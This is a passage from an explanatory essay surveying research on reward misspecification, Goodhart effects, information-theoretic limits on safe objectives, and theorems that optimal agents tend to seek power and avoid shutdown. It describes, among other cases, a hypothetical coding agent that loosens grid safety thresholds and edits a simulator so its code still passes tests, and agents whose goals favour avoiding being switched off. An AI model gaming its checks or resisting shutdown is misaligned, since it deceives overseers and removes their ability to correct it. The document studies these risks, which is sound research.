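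This protection fails when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the reward model overrates one in every 100 million of the base model's answers by 10,000 points or more. If training makes such answers appear once in a thousand, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10 points, while the KL divergence from the base model rises by only about 0.01 nats. If the chance of an error above t points shrank like e⁻ᵗ instead, the same 10-point rise would require about 10 nats, nearly a thousand times as much. In the heavy-tailed case, the other 999 answers in a thousand can stay as they were. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are heavy-tailed but true value is light-tailed, there are policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL divergence, and a true value that approaches a level no higher than the base model's.

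In "catastrophic Goodhart", optimisation achieves nothing. Users of such a model would mostly get the answers they got before, so they would lose only the improvement that training was supposed to bring. The theorem establishes only that such policies exist, and training may find others. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty lets true value grow without bound.

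Kwa and colleagues then examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of sequences, some random and some written by a language model, and searched for sequences with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. For example, a policy that used the best sequence from the search 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the base model but raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, but the study could not observe the errors directly, only the total scores. Both reward models are small by present standards.

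The mildest results assume that the error is independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues think is false in practice. Without that assumption, selection can do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true value, but its tail is heaviest for the worst options. Selecting ever higher scores then makes the expected true value fall without limit. This shows that such harm is possible, but not that any real proxy has errors of this shape.

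Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, further studied errors that depend on true value. If true value and error both follow bell curves, and true value varies more, stricter selection raises the average true value without limit, even when the two are correlated. They call this benign because selection still helps, although the score becomes a poorer guide among the top options. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors tend to occur where true value is small. The average true value is 1 before selection and approaches its minimum of 0 as the score threshold rises, so strict selection does worse than choosing at random.

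A lighter power-law tail speeds up this decline, contrary to what the independent case would suggest. In the example, the expected true value shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts it to about a quarter if b is 3 and to about an eighth if b is 4. Designers therefore could not work out how much harm to expect by measuring the tail alone.

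### What experiments found in 2022

Two sets of experiments in 2022 measured the effect of stronger optimisation on real learning systems. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents score lower on the true reward when trained on a faulty proxy. They designed nine proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules during an epidemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing the Atari game *Riverraid*. They mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

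For five of the nine proxies, the more capable agents earned less true reward, and in four of those cases the drop was abrupt. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped car never got to work.

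Testers could easily have missed the problem in advance. In most of the cases that Pan and colleagues examined, proxy and true reward were positively correlated, even for agents that exploited the proxy; the speed proxy was the exception. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing an agent's actions with those of a trusted agent, but each detector performed poorly on at least one task.

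Greater capability did not always lower the true reward. One *Riverraid* proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks trained on it also earned higher game scores. Some of the failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure because they defined the true reward as the patient's expected costs.

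Their experiments compare stronger agents with weaker ones, so they do not show whether people would have been better off with no agent. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI had a clearer baseline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "gold" standard. This model labelled pairs of answers, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

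The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, two formulas fit the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and the proxy picks one: R = d(α − βd).
- Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself to increase the proxy score: R = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy reward model and the method. Gao and his colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

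"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" sets the initial model's average gold score to zero, so its formulas imply a distance d beyond which the optimised model's answers are worse than the initial model's. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. If the proxy's error were only independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would never have fallen, so the paper attributes the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data.

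Larger proxy reward models had smaller values of β, so gold scores declined less. But making the optimised language model larger had little effect. Gold scores for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This differs from Pan and colleagues' result that larger networks often exploited a proxy more. Gao and his colleagues could not rule out a trend over a wider range, because they tested only two sizes of language model.

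The pattern also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on people's choices without one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fitted their results, measured by how often GPT-4 judged the model's answers better than human ones. The decline remained after correcting for answer length. Both studies used a model in place of human judges, so neither measured errors that the judging model shares with the model it judges.

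### Losses without any gain in power

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem and the examples with dependent errors show that optimisation can reduce value below the baseline, leaving people worse off than before. Gao and his colleagues' formulas imply the same if optimisation continues far enough. The results for heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true value concern only the loss of gains over the baseline. Pan and colleagues' experiments show only that stronger agents can do worse than weaker ones.

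None of these losses requires an agent to seek power. The reservoir system diverts water it controlled from the start, the car stops on the ramp, and the language model writes worse answers. So a large loss from a misspecified objective is not by itself evidence for Turner's causal claim.

Such a loss is also not always a catastrophe in his sense. If people can still override the reservoir system after it has dried up the river, they can send 5 units to each place the next day. Their attainable utility has hardly fallen unless something in the river has died out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's basic model, the designer chooses a proxy once and never acts again. When they let the designer switch the agent off or replace the proxy at regular intervals, optimisation no longer guarantees a loss. They note that this works only if the agent does not hinder people from adjusting the proxy. Power-seeking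 matters to the argument because an agent with a reason to prevent such corrections could turn a reversible loss into a lasting one.

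## How much information a safe objective needs

A designer who notices that a system is draining the river can add the river to the proxy reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy accept that designers can usually fix a single fault this way. But they argue that a sufficiently capable agent will still cause a catastrophe under almost any fixed objective that scores outcomes, because ruling out every bad outcome in advance would take far too much information. This is the most direct formal argument for the frequency claim.

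Their example is a coding agent that works on the software of a power grid, with an objective that favours fewer outages. Some outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which lowers the outage count. It also modifies the simulator so that its code still passes the simulation tests. The grid now looks more reliable but runs a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout. A designer who had foreseen these two tricks could have penalised both, but there are too many possible tricks to list.

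### Two reference points and a threshold

In the model, an *outcome* is everything that follows from the agent's behaviour. For a coding agent, this would include the prompts, data and test logs it later observes. The designer writes the proxy reward before anyone knows exactly how the environment works. The agent then learns exactly how each policy affects the world and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy reward.

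Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy compare the result with two reference points. The *contemporary value* is the true reward people can expect from the best uninformed policy, one chosen without learning anything about the agent's particular environment or what people want. The *primordial value* is the true reward they can expect when a fully capable agent optimises an uninformed reward function, one that contains no information about their preferences.

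The theory concerns worlds where the contemporary value is much higher than the primordial value. Simple or random behaviour is fairly safe there, and the danger comes from competence. Someone pressing keys at random in a grid control room will probably achieve nothing, but an expert with a strange goal could put the grid into states that no clumsy person would ever produce. An agent counts as catastrophic if its expected true reward is below a *safety threshold*, which lies between the two values.

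The last quantity is an outcome's *attainability*, the chance that a capable agent trying to bring it about would succeed, averaged over all the environments the designer considers possible.

### A special case, step by step

Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. One outcome in 1,000 is safe, and one in a million is attainable. Each policy leads to exactly one attainable outcome, and 90% of policies lead to a safe one. The contemporary value is then 0.9, and the primordial value is 0.001. The designer sets the safety threshold at 0.5.

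The model allows 90% of policies to be safe even when only one attainable outcome in 1,000 is. There are infinitely many policies and outcomes, so it can match the first safe policy with the first safe attainable outcome, the second with the second, and so on. An agent that picks a policy blindly will probably be safe, but one that searches the outcomes for the highest proxy reward will probably be unsafe unless that reward contains information about which outcomes are safe.

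The proof works out how much information that is:

1. Sort the outcomes at random into a million groups, then choose one group at random and make only its members attainable. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, so this is the same problem.
2. The agent will take the outcome with the highest proxy reward in the attainable group. Since the designer doesn't know which group that will be, the proxy reward in effect has to nominate one outcome in each of the million groups.
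3. A nomination made without any information about people's preferences is safe with probability 0.001. Raising this to 0.5 takes at least 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) bits, which is about 4. This is the KL divergence between a 50% chance and a 0.1% chance, measured in bits instead of nats.
4. Knowing that one outcome is safe does not help anyone judge another, so information about one group is useless for the rest. The costs add up to about 4 million bits. The designer cannot save anything by concentrating on a few groups, because each further increase in a group's chance of safety costs more than the last.

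Theorem 1 extends this to less tidy cases. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, V† the safety threshold, and V̄ and σ̄ the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an uninformed reward function. If the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

information in the proxy ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where D is the same KL divergence as in step 3. The left-hand side is the *mutual information* between the proxy reward and the true reward. A designer who conveys preferences in a message of fixed length needs at least that many bits. When true rewards are never negative, as in the special case, the proof lets V̄ alone replace V̄ + σ̄/2.

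### Half a megabyte or half a terabyte

With the threshold at 0.5, the theorem gives the following minimum amounts of information for the special case.

| Attainability of each outcome | 1 in 1,000 outcomes is safe | 1 in a billion is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4 bits | 14 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 bytes | 1.7 kilobytes |
| 1 in a million | half a megabyte | 1.7 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | half a terabyte | 1.7 terabytes |

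Making safe outcomes a million times rarer multiplies the information required by only three and a half, but making outcomes a million times less attainable multiplies it by a million. A company could easily supply half a megabyte of information about human preferences, which is roughly the plain text of a novel, but supplying half a terabyte would be much harder. The argument therefore depends mainly on attainability, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy do not measure for any real system.

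They give a rough estimate for the coding agent. Specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes. Any particular outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the designer would need a contingency plan listing perhaps millions or billions of them, and millions of terabytes would be prohibitive. But the theorem concerns the number of bits needed to identify *some* safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe one completely. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, identifying a safe one takes about 10 bits, however long its description is. It would take terabytes only if safe outcomes were an almost vanishing share of all possible ones.

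Even the smaller figures can exceed the amount of information in some training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers. Each comparison records which answer is better, so it carries at most one bit. If a designer could convey only 300,000 bits in the special case, the agent's outcome would be safe at most about 6.5% of the time. In practice, information also comes from other sources. The reward models in that study started as language models, which had already learned from large amounts of text.

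The theorem gives only the minimum information a safe objective needs. When that minimum is half a megabyte, the theorem does not prove that a safe objective of that size exists.

### When similar outcomes have similar value

Theorem 1 assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, which is false in ordinary life. Someone who knows that a blackout would be terrible on Monday also knows that it would be terrible on Tuesday.

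Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption by dividing outcomes into cells. All the outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, and different cells have independent rewards. The agent can then generalise perfectly within a cell but not at all between cells. The bound keeps the same form, except that p is now the highest attainability of any cell, meaning the chance that a capable agent could reach at least one of the outcomes in it. (If the environment is itself random, p also takes account of how likely the agent is to land in the cell.)

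Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy expect generalisation to make little difference. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the bound stays as high as before.

The opposite assumption nearly eliminates the bound. If a cell contains a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, then at least one is attainable 63% of the time. Under this assumption, the requirement in the numerical example drops from 4 million bits to about 6.

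The truth is probably somewhere in between, but there is reason to doubt that similar outcomes are attainable together. A coding agent's outcomes are hard to attain partly because they include things the agent doesn't control, such as the exact prompts people will send. Two futures in which the grid works well are almost equally good if they differ only in whether an engineer sends a certain request at 9:00 or 9:01, but at most one of them may be attainable in a given environment. Such differences make each exact future hard to attain without making a working grid hard to attain.

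Aouad and colleagues provide some indirect evidence for treating rewards as independent. In their model, true rewards are independent draws from a bell curve, and the maximum gain from optimisation grows roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion only doubles the maximum gain. They tested this by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true rewards and training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

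A good fit to average gains does not establish that the rewards of individual answers are independent, and answers to chat prompts are very different from the possible futures of a power grid. The model of Aouad and colleagues also has no gap between the contemporary and primordial values. In that model, optimising an uninformed proxy gives people the same average reward as not optimising at all, so independent rewards are not enough to produce a catastrophe.

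### The other assumptions

The designer fixes the proxy reward once, before the agent learns about its environment, so nearly all of the 4 million bits in the special case concern groups that turn out to be unattainable. If the agent could first find out which group is attainable and then ask the designer about it, roughly 4 bits would be enough to reach the threshold, and roughly 10 would make a safe choice nearly certain.

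Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy suggest that agents should keep learning people's preferences during deployment, from feedback or by asking about outcomes the agents are unsure of. They do not settle when this would prevent a catastrophe. It would at least require the agent to ask and people to answer correctly.

Aligning agents through conversation can also require a lot of information. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) models alignment as a process in which capable, rational agents communicate until they agree on a set of tasks. They can reach agreement with as high a probability as they like, but if their computing power is limited, the amount of communication can grow exponentially with the size of the task space. Such agreement is a more demanding goal than avoiding catastrophe, since a grid operator and an agent could disagree about many things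 without causing a blackout.

The theorem assumes a perfect optimiser, an agent that knows exactly what every policy would lead to and always takes the best one by its proxy reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that companies often stop training a system early and deploy it with frozen parameters. Such a system does not explicitly optimise any objective once it is in use, though it might behave as if it did. They also prove that an agent under tight enough constraints can do better than the contemporary value even with a poor proxy.

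The theorem assumes that finding out which outcomes are possible reveals nothing about which ones people want. In a later paper, Marklund and colleagues give reasons to doubt this, since the state of the world carries information about human preferences. People have long changed the world to suit themselves, and evolution has adapted them to it, so that they want oxygen, for instance, and the air contains it.

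This does not refute the theorem, which allows ordinary behaviour to lead to good outcomes much more often than chance. The theorem does exclude a tendency for desirable outcomes to be attainable more often than others. Such a tendency surely exists to some extent, since it is easier to keep a hospital running in a city that already has one. The tendency may matter less for a very capable agent, which could also attain many outcomes that nobody has prepared for.

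The very large figures also depend on a primordial value near zero, which means that a capable agent with a goal unrelated to human preferences would almost always produce a terrible outcome. If 40% of outcomes were safe instead of 0.1%, an attainability of one in a million would require less than 4 kilobytes. The near-zero value is a large part of what the frequency claim asserts, though many people who worry about AI find it obvious. The theorem assumes it and extends the danger to objectives that contain some information about what people want, but too little.

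### Understanding a value and optimising it

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have such badly informed goals. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree, but points out that even a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned. A catastrophe would require a much larger error, such as giving far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or valuing some other goal so much that it outweighs everything else. Thorstad asks why anyone would expect errors that large.

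One well-known answer comes from a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given every living person several tumours so that it can test treatments faster. Thorstad replies that such stories make sense for systems whose goals a programmer has to write out in code. Language models already understand morality and instructions well, and he sees no reason to assume a superintelligent system would understand them less.

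To illustrate this, he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to find a cure for cancer fast. It proposed reasonable plans. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

One reply is that understanding a value differs from optimising it. In the model of Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, the agent ranks policies only by expected proxy reward, so it could know people's preferences perfectly and still loosen the safety thresholds. Similarly, a tax adviser may understand exactly what a legislature intended and still recommend the loophole. GPT-4o's answer is evidence of understanding, but because it concerns an imagined situation, it is weaker evidence about what a system would do under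 strong optimisation.

This reply works only if the system's understanding stays separate from its objective. Thorstad's point is stronger if training builds that understanding into the objective, because the proxy reward then contains whatever the system has learned about human preferences. The theorem doesn't restrict where that information comes from. A model with 7 billion parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 14 gigabytes, which is 28,000 times half a megabyte but only about 3% of half a terabyte, and much of that capacity would hold other knowledge. So whether a system's understanding could be enough again depends on attainability.

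It would also have to be accurate about the outcomes an optimiser might choose. An optimiser looks for whichever outcome scores highest, and this may be one that no person has described or judged. Russell published his story in 2019, so GPT-4o may well have been trained on it. The model's refusal to give everyone tumours is reassuring about that outcome, but it is weaker evidence of how the model would rate an unfamiliar one. However, Thorstad points out that many reported examples of systems learning the wrong goal depend on very simple systems. The theorem does not fill this gap, since it provides no evidence that real objectives contain too little information.

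Thorstad objects separately to mathematical theorems about power, which concern a different route to catastrophe.

### Loss of value and loss of ability

The primordial value is an awkward standard for catastrophe because it depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do. Marklund and colleagues used a similar standard in an early version of the March paper and now consider it problematic for this reason. Their later paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, compares an agent with the baseline value, which is what people would get without it, and with the *orthogonal value*. The orthogonal value is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and follows the simplest possible probability distribution, the one the shortest computer program can describe.

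They illustrate orthogonal value with the building game Minecraft. Imagine a player who has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion cells, each of which can hold any of 440 kinds of block. A very simple distribution fills every cell at random. The result would almost certainly contain no parks or buildings, which would be a disaster for the player, but it would still be better than the worst possible result. If the player is afraid of spiders, the worst result might be a city of spider-shaped buildings, which a random arrangement is also very unlikely to produce.

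An agent's performance is *η-catastrophic* if the agent loses at least a fraction η (eta) of the difference between the baseline value and the orthogonal value. In a small gridworld the paper analyses, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is zero, so an agent that achieves 3.9 is 0.5-catastrophic. About 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good state people have already brought about, and the other 3.7 comes from the improvements they are expected to make.

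Turner's definition concerns what people *can* achieve, whereas this one concerns what they *get*. If an agent in the gridworld froze everything in its present state forever, people would keep the 4.1 and lose the 3.7, making the agent about 0.47-catastrophic. The loss is more severe under Turner's definition, because nobody could ever improve anything again.

The newer definition also includes losses that Turner's can miss. For example, lasting manipulation may leave attainable utility high, but it makes the world worse by people's original preferences. Similarly, a plague lowers total value even if humanity later recovers.

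The newer definition has its own drawback because it averages over the designer's uncertainty. If an agent would match the baseline in 90% of cases and fall to the orthogonal value in the other 10%, its performance is only 0.1-catastrophic, though few people would accept a 10% chance of losing everything human activity has built up.

### A catastrophe without power

In the information theorem, catastrophe follows because most attainable outcomes are bad and the proxy reward contains too little information to pick out the good ones. The theorem does not model power. Its agent does not gather resources or avoid being switched off, and no other agent competes with it. The coding agent's tricks fit this description, since it edits thresholds and a simulator it can already access.

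Greater power would make the designer's task easier in one respect. If an agent could attain any outcome, the designer would have to identify only one safe outcome, and the bound in the special case would fall to about 4 bits. The objective needs a lot of information when the designer cannot predict which outcomes will be possible, because it then has to cover a huge number of contingencies.

If its assumptions hold, the theorem supports the frequency claim but not the causal claim. It covers any objective a designer could write with a limited amount of information, so it does not have to treat all goals as equally likely, which is a weakness of arguments that count goals.

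It doesn't explain why people would fail to repair the damage. An outcome in the model is a whole future, including any repairs people make, so a catastrophic outcome is one in which they fail to repair the damage. A blackout might destroy equipment before anyone could react. In slower disasters, something else must keep people from stepping in, and Turner's answer is that the agent has taken away their power to do so.

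## Why most goals favour keeping options open

The second premise of the argument for catastrophe is that, in a complex world, most unaligned goals give an agent a reason to take away people's power to intervene. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalised Omohundro's and Bostrom's informal argument in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in some environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Their proofs concern the choices of a single agent and do not establish that it would gather resources or harm anyone.

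### A doorway with two exits

A robot stands in a doorway. It can switch itself off permanently or walk into a hall that leads to a kitchen, a bathroom and a study. It cannot stop in the hall, and it will stay forever in whichever room it enters. It therefore has four possible final states: shutdown and the three rooms.

Suppose the robot maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future. The rewards for the doorway and the hall then make no difference, because the robot spends at most one step in each. Its optimal policy is to go to the final state with the highest reward.

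If the four final states have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, there are 24 possible goals.

| Final state with the reward of 4 | Number of goals | Best move from the doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 6 | Switch off |
| Kitchen | 6 | Enter the hall |
| Bathroom | 6 | Enter the hall |
| Study | 6 | Enter the hall |

Eighteen goals favour the hall and six favour shutdown, because three of the four final states lie beyond the hall. None of the goals includes survival or freedom of choice as an end in itself.

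A different argument gives the same result without a list. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the kitchen produces a goal that favours the hall, because the kitchen now has the highest reward. Swapping shutdown's reward with the bathroom's or the study's has the same effect. Each goal that favours shutdown therefore yields three goals that favour the hall, and no two swaps produce the same goal, so at least three times as many goals favour the hall as favour shutdown. This kind of argument is useful in larger worlds, where it can be very hard to find the optimal policy for even one goal.

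### The POWER formula

One common view in philosophy is that power is the ability to bring about a range of outcomes. Turner and colleagues turn this ability into an average. For a state s and a discount rate γ, their formula is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Its parts are as follows:

- R is a reward function from some chosen distribution of goals, and E is the average over that distribution.
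- V*_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, which is the same quantity as Turner's attainable utility.
- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the present state, since the agent receives it whatever it does next.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ puts the result on the scale of a single step. A reward of 1 at every future step is worth 9 in total if γ is 0.9 and 99 if γ is 0.99, and the total grows without limit as γ approaches 1. The factor turns each of these totals back into 1.

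Suppose the robot is in the hall with γ = 0.9, and its goal gives 0.2 for each step in the kitchen, 0.9 for the bathroom and 0.5 for the study. Its best plan is to go to the bathroom and stay there forever, which is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 on top of the hall's reward. Dividing by 9 gives 0.9. So each goal contributes the highest of its three room rewards to the average.

If all rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the highest of n rewards averages n/(n + 1). The robot's POWER is therefore 3/4 in the hall and 1/2 in shutdown. Shutdown scores 1/2 instead of zero because, although the robot can do nothing there, its reward for being shut down still averages 1/2 across goals. In the doorway, POWER depends on γ. It is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because only the choice between two next states matters, and close to 4/5 when γ is near 1, because the robot is in effect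 choosing among four final states.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Because this definition compares actions, the same agent can seek POWER at one step and give it up at the next. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal account of the theory, gives the example of a clown who gains POWER by stealing millions of dollars from organised crime, then loses it by burning the money. The robot in the hall also loses POWER, from 3/4 to 1/2, when it enters a room, which it must do under every goal. People likewise earn money to spend it. No theorem can therefore establish that optimal agents always accumulate POWER, and the theorems can only cover what these agents do when they must choose between more and less of it.

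Choices matter to a far-sighted agent mainly when they are hard to undo. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty. Turner and colleagues prove that the POWER of the two states then differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 if γ is 0.99.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" considers an older measure from information theory called *empowerment*. In a deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about n steps from now. But the choice of n is arbitrary, and the paper gives a small example in which the score depends on whether n is odd or even. POWER has no such cut-off, because the discount rate already determines how much later steps count.

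Like attainable utility, POWER counts policies that nobody could ever discover. By the formula, anyone near a lottery shop has the power to win, since some policy buys the right ticket. To fix this, an appendix to the 2021 paper proposes replacing the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. In its example, the left branch of a fork leads to two final states that are easy to find. The right branch leads to three, but two of them can each be reached only by one exact action out of an astronomical number. The original formula generally gives the right branch more POWER, but the left branch offers more to an agent that has not found the two rare actions. With uniform rewards, the agent's POWER at the fork is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five.

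### Counting goals by swapping rewards

POWER depends on the distribution of goals. If the only goal in the distribution rewards shutdown and nothing else, shutdown has the highest POWER of any state. habryka raised this objection to Turner's talk in 2020. Early versions of the theory avoided such cases by assuming that every state's reward came independently from the same distribution. By July 2021, Turner and colleagues had replaced this assumption with an argument that counts swaps of rewards between states.

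A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all versions of it that result from changing which state gets which reward. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, made in the same way. Turner and colleagues say that an inequality holds for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many versions satisfy it as reverse it. They compare this to a vote, and versions for which the two sides are equal in effect abstain.

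In the doorway example, the full count includes the rewards for the doorway and the hall. If all six rewards differ, there are 720 versions, of which 540 favour the hall and 180 favour shutdown. But the definition of "most" also allows much narrower results, including an even split and an orbit in which every version is a tie. To rule out an even split in every orbit, Turner and colleagues state an extra condition for each theorem, under which the opposite inequality does not hold for most goals.

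The other central idea is that one set of options can contain a *copy* of another. An option is a record of how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. The larger set contains a copy of the smaller one if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. For example, swapping shutdown with the kitchen turns "shutdown forever" into "kitchen forever", which is one of the three long-run options beyond the hall. When applying the theorems, we can ignore options that are never uniquely best. If the robot could also walk back and forth between the kitchen and the bathroom, its average reward would lie between those of the two rooms, so it could always do at least as well by staying in the better one.

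The count is a partial answer to habryka. If a weighting of goals makes agents prefer to shut themselves off, at least as many of its rearrangements make them prefer the rooms as make them prefer shutdown. But if designers' goals followed the original weighting, their agents would still shut themselves off. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of a goal are more likely than others, because designers try to write good reward functions. They add that it may still be hard to find a version that does not reward harmful power-seeking.

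### Options and shutdown

Proofs that cover every discount rate require a very close match between the options that follow two actions, in which one set contains a copy of the other. For most goals, the action with more options is then at least as likely to be optimal, and it also tends to seek more POWER. The optimality result requires that the agent can reach the states that follow either action only by taking one of the two. The POWER result requires that the agent cannot return to its starting point after taking the more restrictive action.

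Turner gave Filan an everyday example. Before going shopping, you can phone a friend and either ask for a lift or say "I hate you, get out of my life." If you ask for a lift, you can still do anything you could have done after the insult, and you also have the option of a lift. Most shopping goals therefore favour asking, however patient the shopper is.

The doorway does not meet this condition because the robot reaches a room one step later than it would reach shutdown. If all rewards, including the hall's, are independent and uniform, the hall is the better choice with probability 1/2 + γ/4. This probability is 50% when only the next step's reward counts (γ = 0), 72.5% when γ = 0.9, and nearly 75% as γ approaches 1.

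When the match is inexact, the result can reverse. Turner's informal account describes a small world where one move ends all choice and another leaves one choice open. For a certain discount rate and a skewed distribution of rewards, the move that ends all choice has about a 91% chance of being optimal. The other path combines rewards from several states, which tends to even them out and makes a very high total less likely.

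The results for long-run agents require weaker assumptions. For an agent that maximises average reward, only its eventual destinations matter, not how long it takes to reach them. These destinations can be final states, repeating loops or, in a world with chance events, stable patterns of visits to states. If one set of destinations contains a copy of another, and neither shares any states with the remaining destinations, the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal destination for most goals.

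For most goals, therefore, a given state is not the best place to stay forever, provided the agent could stay somewhere else instead. If there are at least two other places, the opposite claim, that the state is best for most goals, is false. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which they model as a final state. A robot that idles in the middle of a room can leave again, so their result implies only that it will tend not to stay there, not that it will avoid the spot. But an agent cannot leave shutdown, so if its best destination is elsewhere, it must avoid being switched off.

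The same reasoning applies to games. In a noughts and crosses position in Turner's informal account, five moves end the game and a sixth continues it, leading to one of five other final positions. If every final position is equally likely to have the highest reward, continuing is a far-sighted agent's best move half the time, and each of the other moves is best a tenth of the time. In *Pac-Man*, a player about to meet a ghost can die or escape and reach thousands of other destinations. Escaping is optimal in the long run for most goals, although few of those goals resemble the game's usual score.

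The Pac-Man result assumes that the "game over" screen shows how the game ended. When Filan asked what would happen if the screen always looked the same, Turner answered that agents maximising average reward would have no general tendency to stay alive. Every game would end on the same screen, so an agent's long-run average reward would be the same whatever it did. Filan suggested that these agents were a bad model of smart agents in this case. Turner agreed and said he would instead look at agents that care a great deal about the future but still discount it slightly.

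The count therefore depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the doorway robot could shut down in three places, and the model treated these as separate states, each side would have three final states and the goals would split evenly. Modelling shutdown as a single state is natural when nothing further happens to the agent, but the result depends substantially on that choice.

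All these theorems assume a finite number of states and actions, an agent that observes the complete state of the world, and optimal policies. They also require exact symmetry, which irregular chance events can easily break. Turner told Filan he suspected that changing a probability by 0.0001 would only slightly weaken the conclusions, but he had not proved this. The results for average reward have also been only partly extended to ordinary discounting. POWER changes smoothly with the discount factor γ, so an action that strictly seeks more POWER in the long-run case also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the question of whether the same holds for optimality to future work. Turner said that the paper should not, by itself, significantly change anyone's view of the real-world risk from AI.

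### When gaining POWER is a detour

An appendix to the 2021 paper shows that the action that gains more POWER is not always optimal for most goals, even though POWER is the ability to achieve goals. In its example, rewards are independent and uniform, and γ approaches 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for only a third of goals, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for the other two thirds.

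A slightly different building gives the same figures. From a junction, one door leads straight to a hall with two final rooms. Another leads to a lobby, from which the robot can enter a third final room or walk on into the same hall. Suppose only the three final rooms carry reward. For γ close to 1, the lobby has a POWER of almost exactly 3/4, since all three rooms can still be reached from it, and the hall has 2/3. But two thirds of the time the best room is one of the two in the hall, and the direct door leads there one step sooner, so the robot should go through the lobby only if the third room is best.

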